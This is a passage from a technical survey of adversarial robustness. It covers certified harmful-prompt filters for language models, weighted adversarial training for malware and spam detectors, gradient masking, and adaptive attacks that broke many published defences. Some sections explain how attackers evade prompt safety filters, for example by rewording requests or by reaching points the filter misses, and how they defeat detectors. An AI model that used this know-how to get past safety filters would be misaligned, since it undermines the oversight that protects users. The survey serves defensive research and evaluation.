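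Each extra check increases the chance of blocking a harmless prompt by mistake. To limit this, the researchers trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts as well as complete ones. With up to 30 tokens removed from the end, Llama 2 wrongly blocked at most 3% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT at most 2%.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add text. The table gives results for DistilBERT on 120 harmless prompts, so one mistake is 0.8% of the total.

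| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens covered | Harmless prompts blocked | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, anywhere | 30 | 1.7% | 0.3 seconds |
| Scattered anywhere | 2 | 0% | 0.3 seconds |
| Scattered anywhere | 4 | 0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | 0.8% | 28 seconds |

These prompts averaged only 14 tokens. Removing every combination of up to six tokens from a 14-token prompt produces about 6,500 versions, but a 30-token prompt produces about 768,000. The harmless prompts were also clearly innocent, such as requests to describe the life of Marie Curie, so a filter would probably block more of the borderline questions that real users ask.

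Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that give up the certificate. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, in under 0.03 seconds each. The attacks appended at most 20 tokens, a length that the full method certifies easily. Its guarantee therefore covers the full change made by this kind of attack, whereas the effective malware attacks made larger changes than the guarantees covered.

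The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, because the original wording then never appears among the shortened versions. Covering rewording would require a guarantee about meaning. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins (2026) argues that the usual small distances around an input have no clear meaning for prompts, and examines the filter's internal numerical representations instead. He enclosed the representations of known harmful prompts in boxes and used formal methods to check whether a filter would flag every point inside. He trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and all of them failed to flag some points in every arrangement of boxes he tried, despite good scores in ordinary tests. Such a point is not necessarily a usable attack, since there may be no real prompt that produces it.

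## What happened when both strategies were tested on the same detectors?

Neither strategy was clearly better. In adversarial training, giving influential features larger perturbation budgets stopped slightly more attacks than giving every feature the same budget. Knowing which features attackers could change helped much more. When researchers proved limits that hold for every input, capping the influence of features that are easy to change reduced detection less than enforcing smoothness on one spam task, but more on another. A third group, working on Android malware, concluded that smoothness matters less than training on the features attackers change, but they tested only one rough measure of smoothness.

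### Equal and unequal budgets in adversarial training

Erdemir and colleagues trained neural networks on perturbations that satisfy ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε and compared them with networks trained on the usual ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. They tried several choices of the matrix Ω:

- With Shapley weights, a feature with twice the Shapley value can change twice as far for the same cost.
- Correlation weights do the same, but measure influence by how strongly a feature correlates with the label.
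- Covariance weights make a change expensive if it breaks the usual relationships between features. One version learns these relationships from all the training data and another only from the harmless class.
- An expert mask allows changes only to features that attackers are known to alter.

Covariance weights reflect how features vary together in the data, not how much they influence the decision. In the credit data, for example, the loan amount and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. Raising both by one standard deviation has a weighted size of about 1.1, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has a weighted size of about 2.3. Measured in standard deviations, the Euclidean length is 1.4 in both cases. The network therefore trains mostly on changes that keep an input looking typical.

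To compare the methods fairly, the researchers chose ε for each so that the perturbations had about the same average Euclidean length.

The published algorithm may not make full use of the weights. It takes the same gradient steps as ordinary PGD, then scales the whole perturbation down by a single factor to fit the weighted budget. Suppose two features have equal gradients and weights of 0.5 and 2, and ε is 1. Starting from the original input, the algorithm changes both features by about 0.49. The most damaging change within the budget is 1.94 to the first feature and 0.12 to the second, which raises the loss about twice as much. If the experiments followed the published formula, their results probably understate how well weighted budgets can work.

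### Results on Windows malware

The Windows detectors were trained on EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,381 features per file. The attacks added bytes or new sections to real malware without changing what it does. The table shows the share of altered files that each network still detected, averaged over six sets of attacks. A network with ordinary training detected 73%.

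| Average perturbation in training | Uniform | Shapley | Correlation | Covariance, harmless class | Expert mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| 6.7 | 86.3% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| 18 | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 95.8% |

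Shapley weights beat the uniform budget at every size, but their lead shrank from 2.5 points at the smallest size to 0.3 points at size 18, less than the reported variation between training runs. The expert mask's lead grew to more than seven points. Accuracy on unaltered files ranged from 94.9% to 96.3% across all the methods, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

The mask relied on knowledge of the test attacks that a real defender might lack. The researchers noticed that these attacks affected only three groups of features, which describe the file's byte values and its sections, so they allowed changes only to those groups during training. They call this the best case for expert knowledge. The experiment does not show how the masked network would perform against an attack that changed other features, such as the list of imported functions.

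### Credit, social media spam and PDF files

Erdemir and colleagues ran the same comparison on loan applications and Twitter spam, and a smaller one on PDF malware. The next table gives the share of altered inputs that each network classified correctly. For each method, it uses the perturbation size that worked best, since a defender would normally choose that size.

| Task | Ordinary training | Uniform | Shapley | Correlation | Covariance, harmless class |
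|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Credit risk | 60.0% | 70.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Twitter spam | 17.5% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| PDF malware | 11.1% | 87.4% | – | – | 92.9% |

The credit result is weak evidence. The test used 155 altered applications, so a lead of 0.7 points amounts to about one application. The ordinary network also classified only 69.7% of unaltered applications correctly. Approving everyone would have worked about as well, since 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks.

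On Twitter spam, the methods differed more when the perturbations were small. At an average size of 0.3, the network trained with Shapley weights detected 66.5% of altered spam, compared with 58.3% for uniform training. At size 0.7, the Shapley network led by less than one percentage point, and training with covariance weights from the harmless class did slightly worse than uniform training.

The largest lead at the best sizes was 5.5 points, on PDF malware. That experiment used covariance weights and did not test either of the influence-based methods, so it provides little evidence about whether defenders should concentrate on influential features. It suggests, however, that equal budgets are not the best choice for this kind of data. Accuracy on unaltered PDFs was 97.8% with covariance weights and 97.6% with uniform training, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training.

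### Were the attacks aimed at each network?

The two strategies were mostly not tested on the same detectors. For Windows malware, Erdemir and colleagues tested every network on the same six sets of altered files. They built one set to evade an ordinary network, one to evade a network trained with a uniform perturbation budget, and one to evade a detector made of decision trees. They made the other three by adding fixed content without using any detector. No attack therefore targeted the networks trained with weighted budgets.

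Although one set targeted a uniformly trained network, the detailed results do not suggest that this put uniform training at a disadvantage. At an average size of 6.7, that set evaded the uniform network 33% of the time and the Shapley-weighted network 30%. The set built against the ordinary network produced a larger gap, 23% versus 17%. But an attack built against the Shapley-weighted network might have evaded it more often than either set did.

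The PDF attacks came from an existing collection of files made with EvadeML, so they could not be tailored to the new networks. Tong and colleagues had instead used EvadeML to search for weaknesses in each detector. For credit and Twitter spam, Erdemir and colleagues describe one main set of altered examples per task and no new attack for each network.

Testing at a single attack strength can also hide how quickly a defence fails. *TabularBench* (2024) tested adversarially trained networks on a dataset of web addresses. When the attacker's Euclidean budget rose from the standard 0.5 to 5, the robust accuracy of one type, TabNet, fell to zero. TabNet stayed above 40% when its adversarial training also used data augmentation.

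Certificates avoid the problem of choosing an attack. Erdemir and colleagues calculated them for 1,000 Twitter spam accounts, using the same uniform budget for two networks. They could certify 43.0% of the accounts for the network trained with covariance weights and 34.7% for the uniformly trained one. This supports unequal budgets, but again does not test influence-based ones.

The researchers also checked the effect of perturbation size, because two methods can have the same average size while one sometimes trains on much larger changes. In one test on Twitter spam, a uniformly trained network withstood 30.5% of attacks and a network trained with covariance weights withstood 61.8%. When the researchers also applied the uniform limit to every weighted perturbation, the second figure fell to 47.9%. Nearly half of the advantage therefore depended on perturbations larger than the uniform limit.

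### A comparison with attacks built for each detector

Chen, Wang and colleagues set budgets by cost instead of influence. They estimated a Twitter spammer's cost to raise or lower each feature of a link, using four levels from negligible to high. They then trained decision trees to withstand larger changes in the cheaper directions.

The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and solved an optimization problem to find the lowest-cost change that would evade it. The best detector raised the attack cost to 10.6 times that under ordinary training. Cost-based training also achieved higher accuracy, fewer false positives and higher attack costs than an earlier method that used a uniform ℓ∞ budget.

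Cost-based training still did better, even though the attacks were stronger than those in the previous study. The attacker's costs matched the budgets used in training, so the test did not measure what happens when the defender's estimates are wrong. The two methods also used different training algorithms. On four other datasets, where both algorithms used uniform budgets, the one used for cost-based training increased the change needed for evasion by an average factor of 1.25 for one type of tree model and 1.7 for another. Some of the advantage of cost-based training on Twitter may therefore have come from the algorithm rather than the costs.

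Larger budgets were not always better. They generally lowered accuracy and raised false positives, but did not necessarily make the detector harder to evade.

### Proving limits for every input

Chen, Liao and colleagues compared the strategies using proofs instead of attacks. Their detectors consist of rules, each of which changes the score by a fixed amount when all its conditions hold. One example rule subtracts 1.71 from an account's score if links make up less than 28.5% of its tweets and it has fewer than about 1,430 followers.

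Training alternates between improving the detector and repairing it:

1. The algorithm adds a decision tree, written as rules, to improve accuracy.
2. A solver looks for two inputs that violate the required limit on the score.
3. If it finds such a pair, the algorithm adds a constraint that removes the violation and trains the detector again.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no violation exists, then returns to step 1.

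The proof can cover infinitely many inputs because the rules compare features with a finite number of thresholds. Two inputs on the same side of every threshold get the same score, so the solver only has to consider a finite number of combinations.

Suppose the defender wants changes in the share of links to move the score by at most 1. In the researchers' example, the solver found that reducing that share from 0.9 to 0.223 changed the score of an account with 2,000 followers by 1.31. The next round of training had to bring those two scores within 1 of each other.

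The researchers applied this method to both strategies. To cap influence, they used their stability property, with a limit of 8 on how far each low-cost feature can move the score. Eight of the 15 Twitter account features were low-cost, as were four of the 25 features of links posted on Twitter. To enforce smoothness, they used their "small neighborhood" property, which limits the effect of small changes to every feature at once.

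| Detector | Spam accounts detected | False positives | Spam links detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision trees | 87.0% | 2.3% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Capped influence | 86.0% | 2.1% | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| Smoothness | 83.9% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.8% |

Capping influence reduced performance less than enforcing smoothness did when detecting accounts, but more when detecting links. On a third task, detecting websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, the capped and smooth detectors both caught every malicious site with 0.3% false positives, the same as ordinary trees.

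Combining the strategies was possible but reduced detection further. A spam account detector that satisfied both limits and three other properties caught 81.6% of spam, with 2.4% false positives.

Proving the limits for every input also had drawbacks that local training did not. Adversarially trained neural networks with local versions of the two limits detected about 99% of spam links, with 3.0% false positives, but both networks violated the global limits. Training a verified detector typically took 29 hours for accounts and three days for links, while ordinary trees took one minute.

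### Why the order reversed

The table doesn't show which strategy reduces detection performance less, because the limits differ in strength. The smoothness limit let the score move by up to 5 for accounts when each feature changed by up to 0.1 standard deviations, and by up to 15 for links when each feature changed by up to 1.5 standard deviations. There is no common scale for comparing either limit with a cap of 8 on each low-cost feature.

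Which strategy did better on accounts depended on the cap the researchers set on influence. When they tightened it from 8 to 4, detection fell to 83.5% and false positives rose to 3.1%, so capping influence did worse than smoothness on both measures. With a cap of 2, detection was 83.3%, with 2.9% false positives.

On each task, the detector that lost more accuracy met both limits, while the other met only its own. The smooth detector of spam accounts met the cap on low-cost features, although the researchers had not required it to. For links, the detector with capped influence also met the smoothness limit. Part of the extra accuracy loss may therefore be due to the extra protection.

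The difference on accounts was also fairly small. About half of the 4,000 test accounts were spam, so 2.1 percentage points is about 43 accounts. The researchers reported one detector for each setting.

Limiting how far a change can move the score does not protect every decision. These detectors flag an input when its score is at least zero, and the logistic function can convert the score into a confidence level. With a cap of 8, the proof guarantees only that detections with at least 99.97% confidence will survive one low-cost change. The smoothness limits require 99.3% confidence for accounts and more than 99.9999% for links. Real changes may move the score less than the limits allow, but the study did not measure how often attacks evaded the finished detectors.

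The limits also don't account for the scale of the scores. A fair comparison would need to relate each limit to the detector's margins, as a certified radius does.

Another property in the study requires that changing one low-cost feature never overturn a detection made with at least 98% confidence. The detector trained with this property caught 97.6% of spam links, with 5.4% false positives. Ordinary trees of the same capacity, trained without the four low-cost features, caught 79.9%. Low-cost features can therefore be too useful to discard, even though attackers can change them.

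However, the two detectors offer different protection. A detector without the low-cost features is immune to any combination of changes to them, while the 98% property covers changes to only one at a time. The paper also does not give a false positive rate for the 79.9% result. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 98.6% with the low-cost features and 96.1% without them, a much smaller gap.

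### Does smoothness matter less than training on the right features?

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, asked why adversarial training works for some Android malware detectors and fails for others. For the version revised in November 2025, they trained more than 1,000 models with a framework called Rubik over more than six months of work. They varied the apps, the features, the type of model, the attack used in training and the attack's budget.

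The models were linear SVMs, decision trees and deep neural networks. They used either 10,000 Drebin features or a smaller set of 379 features called RAMDA. The attacks differed in what they knew and whether they produced working apps:

- PK-Greedy, the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues used on Sec-SVM, knows everything about the detector and makes changes that a real app can contain.
- EvadeDroid also makes realistic changes, but sees only the detector's answers.
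- JSMA and PGD use gradients to edit the list of features directly, without checking whether a working app could have those features.

The researchers measured the benefit of training by subtracting an ordinary model's robust accuracy from the trained model's. The next table shows this gain in percentage points for some of the neural networks. Rows with the same features use the same perturbation budget.

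| Features | Attack used in training | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| Drebin | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| RAMDA | JSMA | 51.2 | 65.4 |

Training on PK-Greedy protected the Drebin network well against that attack but hardly at all against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA helped against both, although JSMA does not produce realistic apps. With the RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid worked best against both attacks.

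Bostani and colleagues attribute such results to feature overlap. They counted how often training changed each feature and how often a later attack changed it. In the RAMDA networks that resisted attacks well, many of the same features were important in both training and the attack. The researchers recommend checking for this overlap rather than relying on a smooth decision boundary.

*REPLICANT* gives some evidence that coverage matters. It compared training on varied examples, collected while an attack program was still learning, with training on examples optimized separately for each app. Training on the varied examples made detectors more robust to an attack they had not seen. But the two sets of examples came from different attack methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

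### Testing the claim about smoothness

Bostani and colleagues measured smoothness by drawing random inputs within the training budget around an app and recording the share that changed the model's prediction. They call this share roughness, so a lower value means a smoother model. The table shows nine models trained with PGD on RAMDA features. The budget is the number of features that could change, and robust accuracy is measured against PK-Greedy.

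| Model | Budget 50: roughness | Robust accuracy | Budget 55: roughness | Robust accuracy | Budget 60: roughness | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.82 | 58.6% | 0.84 | 57.8% |
| Linear SVM | 0.26 | 74.6% | 0.31 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 77.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.16 | 58.1% | 0.13 | 18.8% | 0.17 | 49.2% |

The decision tree is the clearest evidence against this measure. When its training budget rose from 50 to 55, its robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, while its roughness fell from 0.16 to 0.13. The tree trained with a budget of 55 was the smoothest of the nine models and the easiest to evade. Across all nine, the correlation between roughness and robust accuracy is only about 0.1.

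The nine models are a small sample and come from only three types. The researchers also chose this range of budgets because they had already seen the decision tree's accuracy drop there. The table shows that a model with low roughness can be fragile, but not how often this happens among the other thousand or so models.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the worst change. Suppose a detector fails only when three particular features out of 379 change together. A random change to 50 features includes all three about once in 460 tries, so the detector would seem very smooth. An attacker who knows the detector could simply change those three features.

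Lipschitz constants and certificates concern the worst-case input change, so the decision tree's result is not evidence against them. It does show that a defender should not treat a low rate of prediction changes under random input changes as a sign of security.

High roughness can also be misleading, because random changes include many that would break an app or that no attacker could make. A model may be sensitive to those changes but still resist realistic attacks, which may be why the neural networks kept more than half of their robust accuracy with a roughness above 0.8. This is a reason to enforce smoothness mainly in the directions attackers can use.

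The linear SVM seems to show that a fairly smooth model can also be robust, but its ordinary performance was poor. Its F1 score on the RAMDA features was 71.3% before adversarial training. It fell to 51.8% after PGD training with a budget of 25 and to 51.0% with a budget of 65, which are below and above the budgets in the table. The neural network's score stayed above 81% in similar tests.

Robust accuracy does not reveal this problem because the researchers measured it only on malicious apps that the model had correctly flagged. A detector that flagged every app would have perfect robust accuracy. If the SVM caught 90% of malware, for example, an F1 score of 51% would mean that only about 36% of the apps it flagged were malicious.

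The evidence for feature overlap is also incomplete. Bostani and colleagues show overlap plots for four combinations of training and attack, all involving neural networks that gained substantial robustness. They show none for the decision tree or for a failure, such as the Drebin network that resisted PK-Greedy but not EvadeDroid. Overlap might explain why the tree became so much easier to evade, but nobody has compared the features that training and the attack changed at budgets of 50 and 55.

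## Which defences held up against attackers who knew how they worked?

Adversarial training and certified methods have held up best. When researchers re-tested other defences with attacks that took the defence into account, most of the claimed robustness usually disappeared. This happened to defences that suppress or monitor influential features and to defences that smooth a classifier's input or output. Even the two best approaches have clear limits. The most robust network on a standard image test gets about 26% of images wrong under attack. In a 2025 comparison of eight Android malware detectors, attackers who could change any number of features evaded each detector at least 94% of the time.

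### Why results against fixed attacks mislead

Suppose the owner of the invented spam filter collects messages that got through because spammers had added the word "minutes", then sets that word's weight to zero. The filter now catches every message in the collection. But a spammer can drop the exclamation marks and send the message as plain text, which lowers its score from 6.0 to 4.5, below the threshold of 5. Catching the old messages therefore shows only that the filter stops a trick spammers no longer have any reason to use.

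Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and the gap between the two is especially large when the defender chose the attack before designing the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls success against attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient", and treats testing against attacks adapted to the defence as the most important part of any paper that proposes one.

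Many published defences have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong adaptive attacks defeated all twelve defences it tested.

### How gradient masking works

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. A defence can block these attacks through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary.

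For example, a detector might use the logistic function to turn its score into a probability. At a score of 4, the probability is 0.98 and its slope is about 0.018. Multiplying every score by 50 changes no decisions, because every score keeps its sign. But the score of 4 becomes 200, where the slope of the probability is below 10⁻⁸⁰. Standard single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probability then has no direction to take, while an attack that uses the score itself works as well as before.

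The detector now looks extremely smooth around this input, but the probability still has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 somewhere. It does so over a fiftieth of the previous distance, so the detector's Lipschitz constant is 50 times larger. Gradient masking often makes a classifier flat near the data and steep elsewhere, which a global bound would reveal.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three kinds of unhelpful gradient:

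- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the model rounds its input.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the model makes random choices when it classifies an input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large for an attack to use.

Defenders can cause any of these by accident. They may then sincerely report a robust model, since the attacks they tried did fail.

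Masking can also mislead a defender who measures smoothness instead of running attacks. CLEVER, one such method, samples gradients around an input to estimate the smallest change that would fool the network. If the network first rounds its input to a few levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the estimate is far too high. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) concludes that CLEVER does not give a true lower limit on the change an attacker needs. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids the problem in the logistic example, but accepts that rounding prevents the usual calculation of gradients.

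### How to test a defence

A sound evaluation starts with a stated threat model and directs the attack at the whole defence. If a second model screens inputs for tampering, the attack must produce an input that the classifier mislabels and the second model fails to flag.

Evaluators also run several attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30% of images, with no overlap. Robust accuracy is then at most 40%, although testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

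Several warning signs suggest that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- Attacks that use no gradients, or that someone built against a different model, work better than attacks that use the model's own gradients.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Giving the attack more steps does not increase its success.
- Accuracy stays well above zero even with a huge budget. An attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image plain grey, so a classifier that still seems accurate has merely defeated the attack.

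*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) includes the last of these checks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the evaluator switches to a stronger attack.

Leading defences studied in *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) generally passed these checks but still showed signs of masked gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a different problem, in which one part of the attack's objective dominates the gradient and sends the attack in a poor direction. Careless testing can also weaken an attack, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against using ready-made attack software without checking and tuning it.

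### Switching off the features that react most

*DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) protects a trained image network by removing internal features that attacks exploit. It compares the network's last layer of features on ordinary images and on altered copies, adds up how much each feature changes across the training images, and sets the features that change most to zero. The network needs no retraining.

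On CIFAR-10, a defence that switched off two or three of the 256 features (1%) in one layer of a 164-layer network raised accuracy on altered images from 29.6% to 39.2%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

The result did not carry over well to other networks. On two other CIFAR-10 networks and one for handwritten digits, switching off 1% of the features raised accuracy on altered images by at most about one percentage point. Switching off up to 10% raised it by roughly two to five points.

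The DeepCloak tests all used a single-step gradient attack, and Gao and colleagues seem to have used the same altered images for every version of a network. If so, the attack did not take DeepCloak's mask into account. An attacker who knew about the mask could look for changes that affect the remaining features. Nobody appears to have published a test of DeepCloak against such an attacker, so its first results are evidence of robustness only to the single-step attack.

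### Watching the features instead

AmI, a detector of altered face images, identifies the neurons in a face recognition network that correspond to recognizable attributes such as the eyes or nose. It then builds a copy of the network in which these neurons have more influence and the others less. If the two networks identify a face differently, AmI rejects the image. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, reported that it detected 94% of altered images across seven attacks and wrongly rejected about 10% of ordinary ones.

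Carlini (2019) re-tested the AmI defence in *Is AmI Robust to Adversarial Examples?* Attacks that made no attempt to evade AmI reduced its detection rate to zero when the attacker would accept any wrong identity. The original tests had therefore overstated AmI's protection even against attackers who did not know about it.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a detector that monitors Shapley values instead of neurons. They started with a neural network that finds malicious traffic among internet-connected devices. For each input, they calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each of 39 traffic features contributed to the network's decision, and called the list a fingerprint. A second network learned to compress and reconstruct the fingerprints of unaltered malicious traffic.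 If it reconstructs a new fingerprint badly, the system flags the input as altered.

The table compares this detector with one that the researchers trained on altered inputs. Each test used 10,000 altered inputs and 10,000 unaltered ones.

| Attack | Missed by the fingerprint detector | Missed by the comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest sufficient change) | 96 | 3,351 |
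| False alarms on unaltered inputs | 45 | 265 |

None of these tests was adaptive. The attacker knew everything about the traffic classifier but tried only to fool it, ignoring the fingerprint detector. Sharma and colleagues generated the altered inputs first and calculated their fingerprints afterwards. An adaptive attacker would look for an input that both fools the classifier and has an ordinary fingerprint, but the study did not test how hard that is.

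The published average Shapley values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, which is very unlikely for two different attacks. Both columns may come from the same altered inputs or the same set of results.

### Distillation, squeezing and gradient penalties

Defensive distillation trains a second network on a first network's output probabilities instead of hard labels. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The defender removes this division before using the second network. Its scores are then much larger than usual, so the gradients of its probabilities are almost zero, as in the logistic example.

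A 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network. It attributed the drop to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that used the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes another study that defeated distillation without access to the network's gradients. *DeepCloak* (2018), an unrelated paper with the same name as the feature-masking method, found that distillation usually made only a marginal difference to the size of the change needed to fool a classifier.

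Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions for an image and a simplified copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Xu and colleagues simplified images by reducing the number of colour levels and by smoothing differences between pixels. Against eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the defence, it detected 98% of altered MNIST images and 85% of altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, with about 5% false alarms.

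Reducing the number of colour levels removes many small changes but magnifies others. If a pixel can only be black or white, a change from 0.4 to 0.45 disappears, while a change from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes a change from 0 to 1. The rounding step is therefore flat almost everywhere but has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Xu and colleagues said that robustness to adaptive attackers needed more study. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested an early version of their defence and found that an adaptive attacker could defeat it with small changes. The defence compared two predictions, which only gave the attacker a second condition to satisfy.

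Gradient penalties are harder to judge. They can make a network smoother, whereas distillation mostly rescales its output, but perhaps only close to the training inputs. Xu and colleagues describe an early penalty that improved robustness but reduced accuracy on many tasks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) warns that many defences reduce gradients during training and that this alone does not stop an attacker. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of security until someone has tested the network with strong attacks or proved a bound on the slope around each input.

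### Surveys of broken defences

Two surveys tested groups of recent defences with attacks adapted to each. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

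Most of the seven do not fit either strategy neatly. Five changed the input before classifying it, for example by rounding its values, resizing it at random or replacing it with a similar image from a generative model. One detected altered inputs from the pattern of distances between internal features. Stochastic activation pruning came closest to protecting influential features. It randomly switches off internal features but is more likely to keep those with large values. This randomness made single gradients unreliable, but attackers could average the gradients over many random choices.

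Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences published at leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many of the original papers had included attacks that were meant to be adaptive, but those attacks often targeted only part of the defence or used a poorly chosen objective, so an adaptive test was not enough to make the results reliable.

Two of the thirteen defences kept only large features. One kept the strongest internal features in each layer and set the rest to zero, and the other kept the largest frequency components of an image. The first was designed so that the network's output would jump when a change in the input altered which features were strongest. These jumps disrupted gradients but left the network easy to fool.

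The surveys are therefore better evidence against masked gradients than against either strategy as a whole. They include few defences that directly limit the influence of input features, and no malware detectors that rely on conserved features. The defences they cover all appeared at a few conferences, and most were for images.

### Adversarial training and the current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. If someone finds an attack that reduces a network's accuracy further, RobustBench records the lower result. The best entry for CIFAR-10 is the adversarially trained network mentioned earlier, which learned from 300 million generated images. Its accuracy is 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% when each colour value can change by up to 8/255.

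In tests with AutoAttack, suppressing features briefly seemed to improve on this record. One such defence is MeanSparse, which a defender adds to a trained network. When an internal feature is close to its average value, MeanSparse replaces it with that average. This removes small variations that attackers might exploit and leaves larger ones unchanged.

The table shows RobustBench results for two adversarially trained networks before and after this addition. Both tests allow changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

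| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse added | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes.)

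The gains of one and a half to two points disappeared when the attack took MeanSparse into account. MeanSparse is flat near each feature's average, which blocks the gradient there, so the adapted attack calculated gradients using a smooth approximation. According to RobustBench, the CIFAR-100 network then scored slightly lower than the version without MeanSparse, as did the CIFAR-10 network. The differences of 0.4 and 0.6 points are too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but the results give no evidence of a benefit.

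*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the same networks by their AutoAttack results, so it still lists MeanSparse as the most robust for CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. A standard attack is useful for comparing many networks, but a defence that happens to interfere with that attack can score higher than its robustness warrants.

Channel suppression has a similar aim to MeanSparse but works during training. A channel is a group of internal features that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) observed that altered images activate channels more evenly than ordinary images do, including channels that contribute little to recognizing the correct class. They added a component that learns how important each channel is to each class and turns down the unimportant ones. They reported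 that this made adversarially trained networks more robust.

A network of this kind will probably withstand many attacks because of its adversarial training, whether or not the suppression helps. To measure what the suppression adds, an evaluator needs to attack that component as well and compare the result with the original network's. MeanSparse's apparent gain disappeared in this comparison.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, Bunzel could match 96 robust networks to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate. More than half of these matches were to a similar design, but the difference was 7.9 points when only exact matches were counted. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the average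 difference was 8.5 points.

The comparison with the best ordinary networks of any design is less favourable, with average differences of 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. Part of these differences comes from newer designs rather than robustness. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the difference was 5.9 points.

Robustness to one kind of change also transfers poorly to others, as the theorem about sparse and dense attackers suggests. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the RobustBench networks with several measures of perturbation size, to find worst-case failures that a single measure can miss. A robust accuracy of 73.71% therefore applies only to the kind and maximum size of change tested.

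### Android detectors re-tested

The clearest comparison between attackers who know a defence and attackers who don't comes from Android malware. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, trained eight detectors on a dataset of 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018. They represented each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features from Drebin, leaving out some that are especially easy to change, such as package names.

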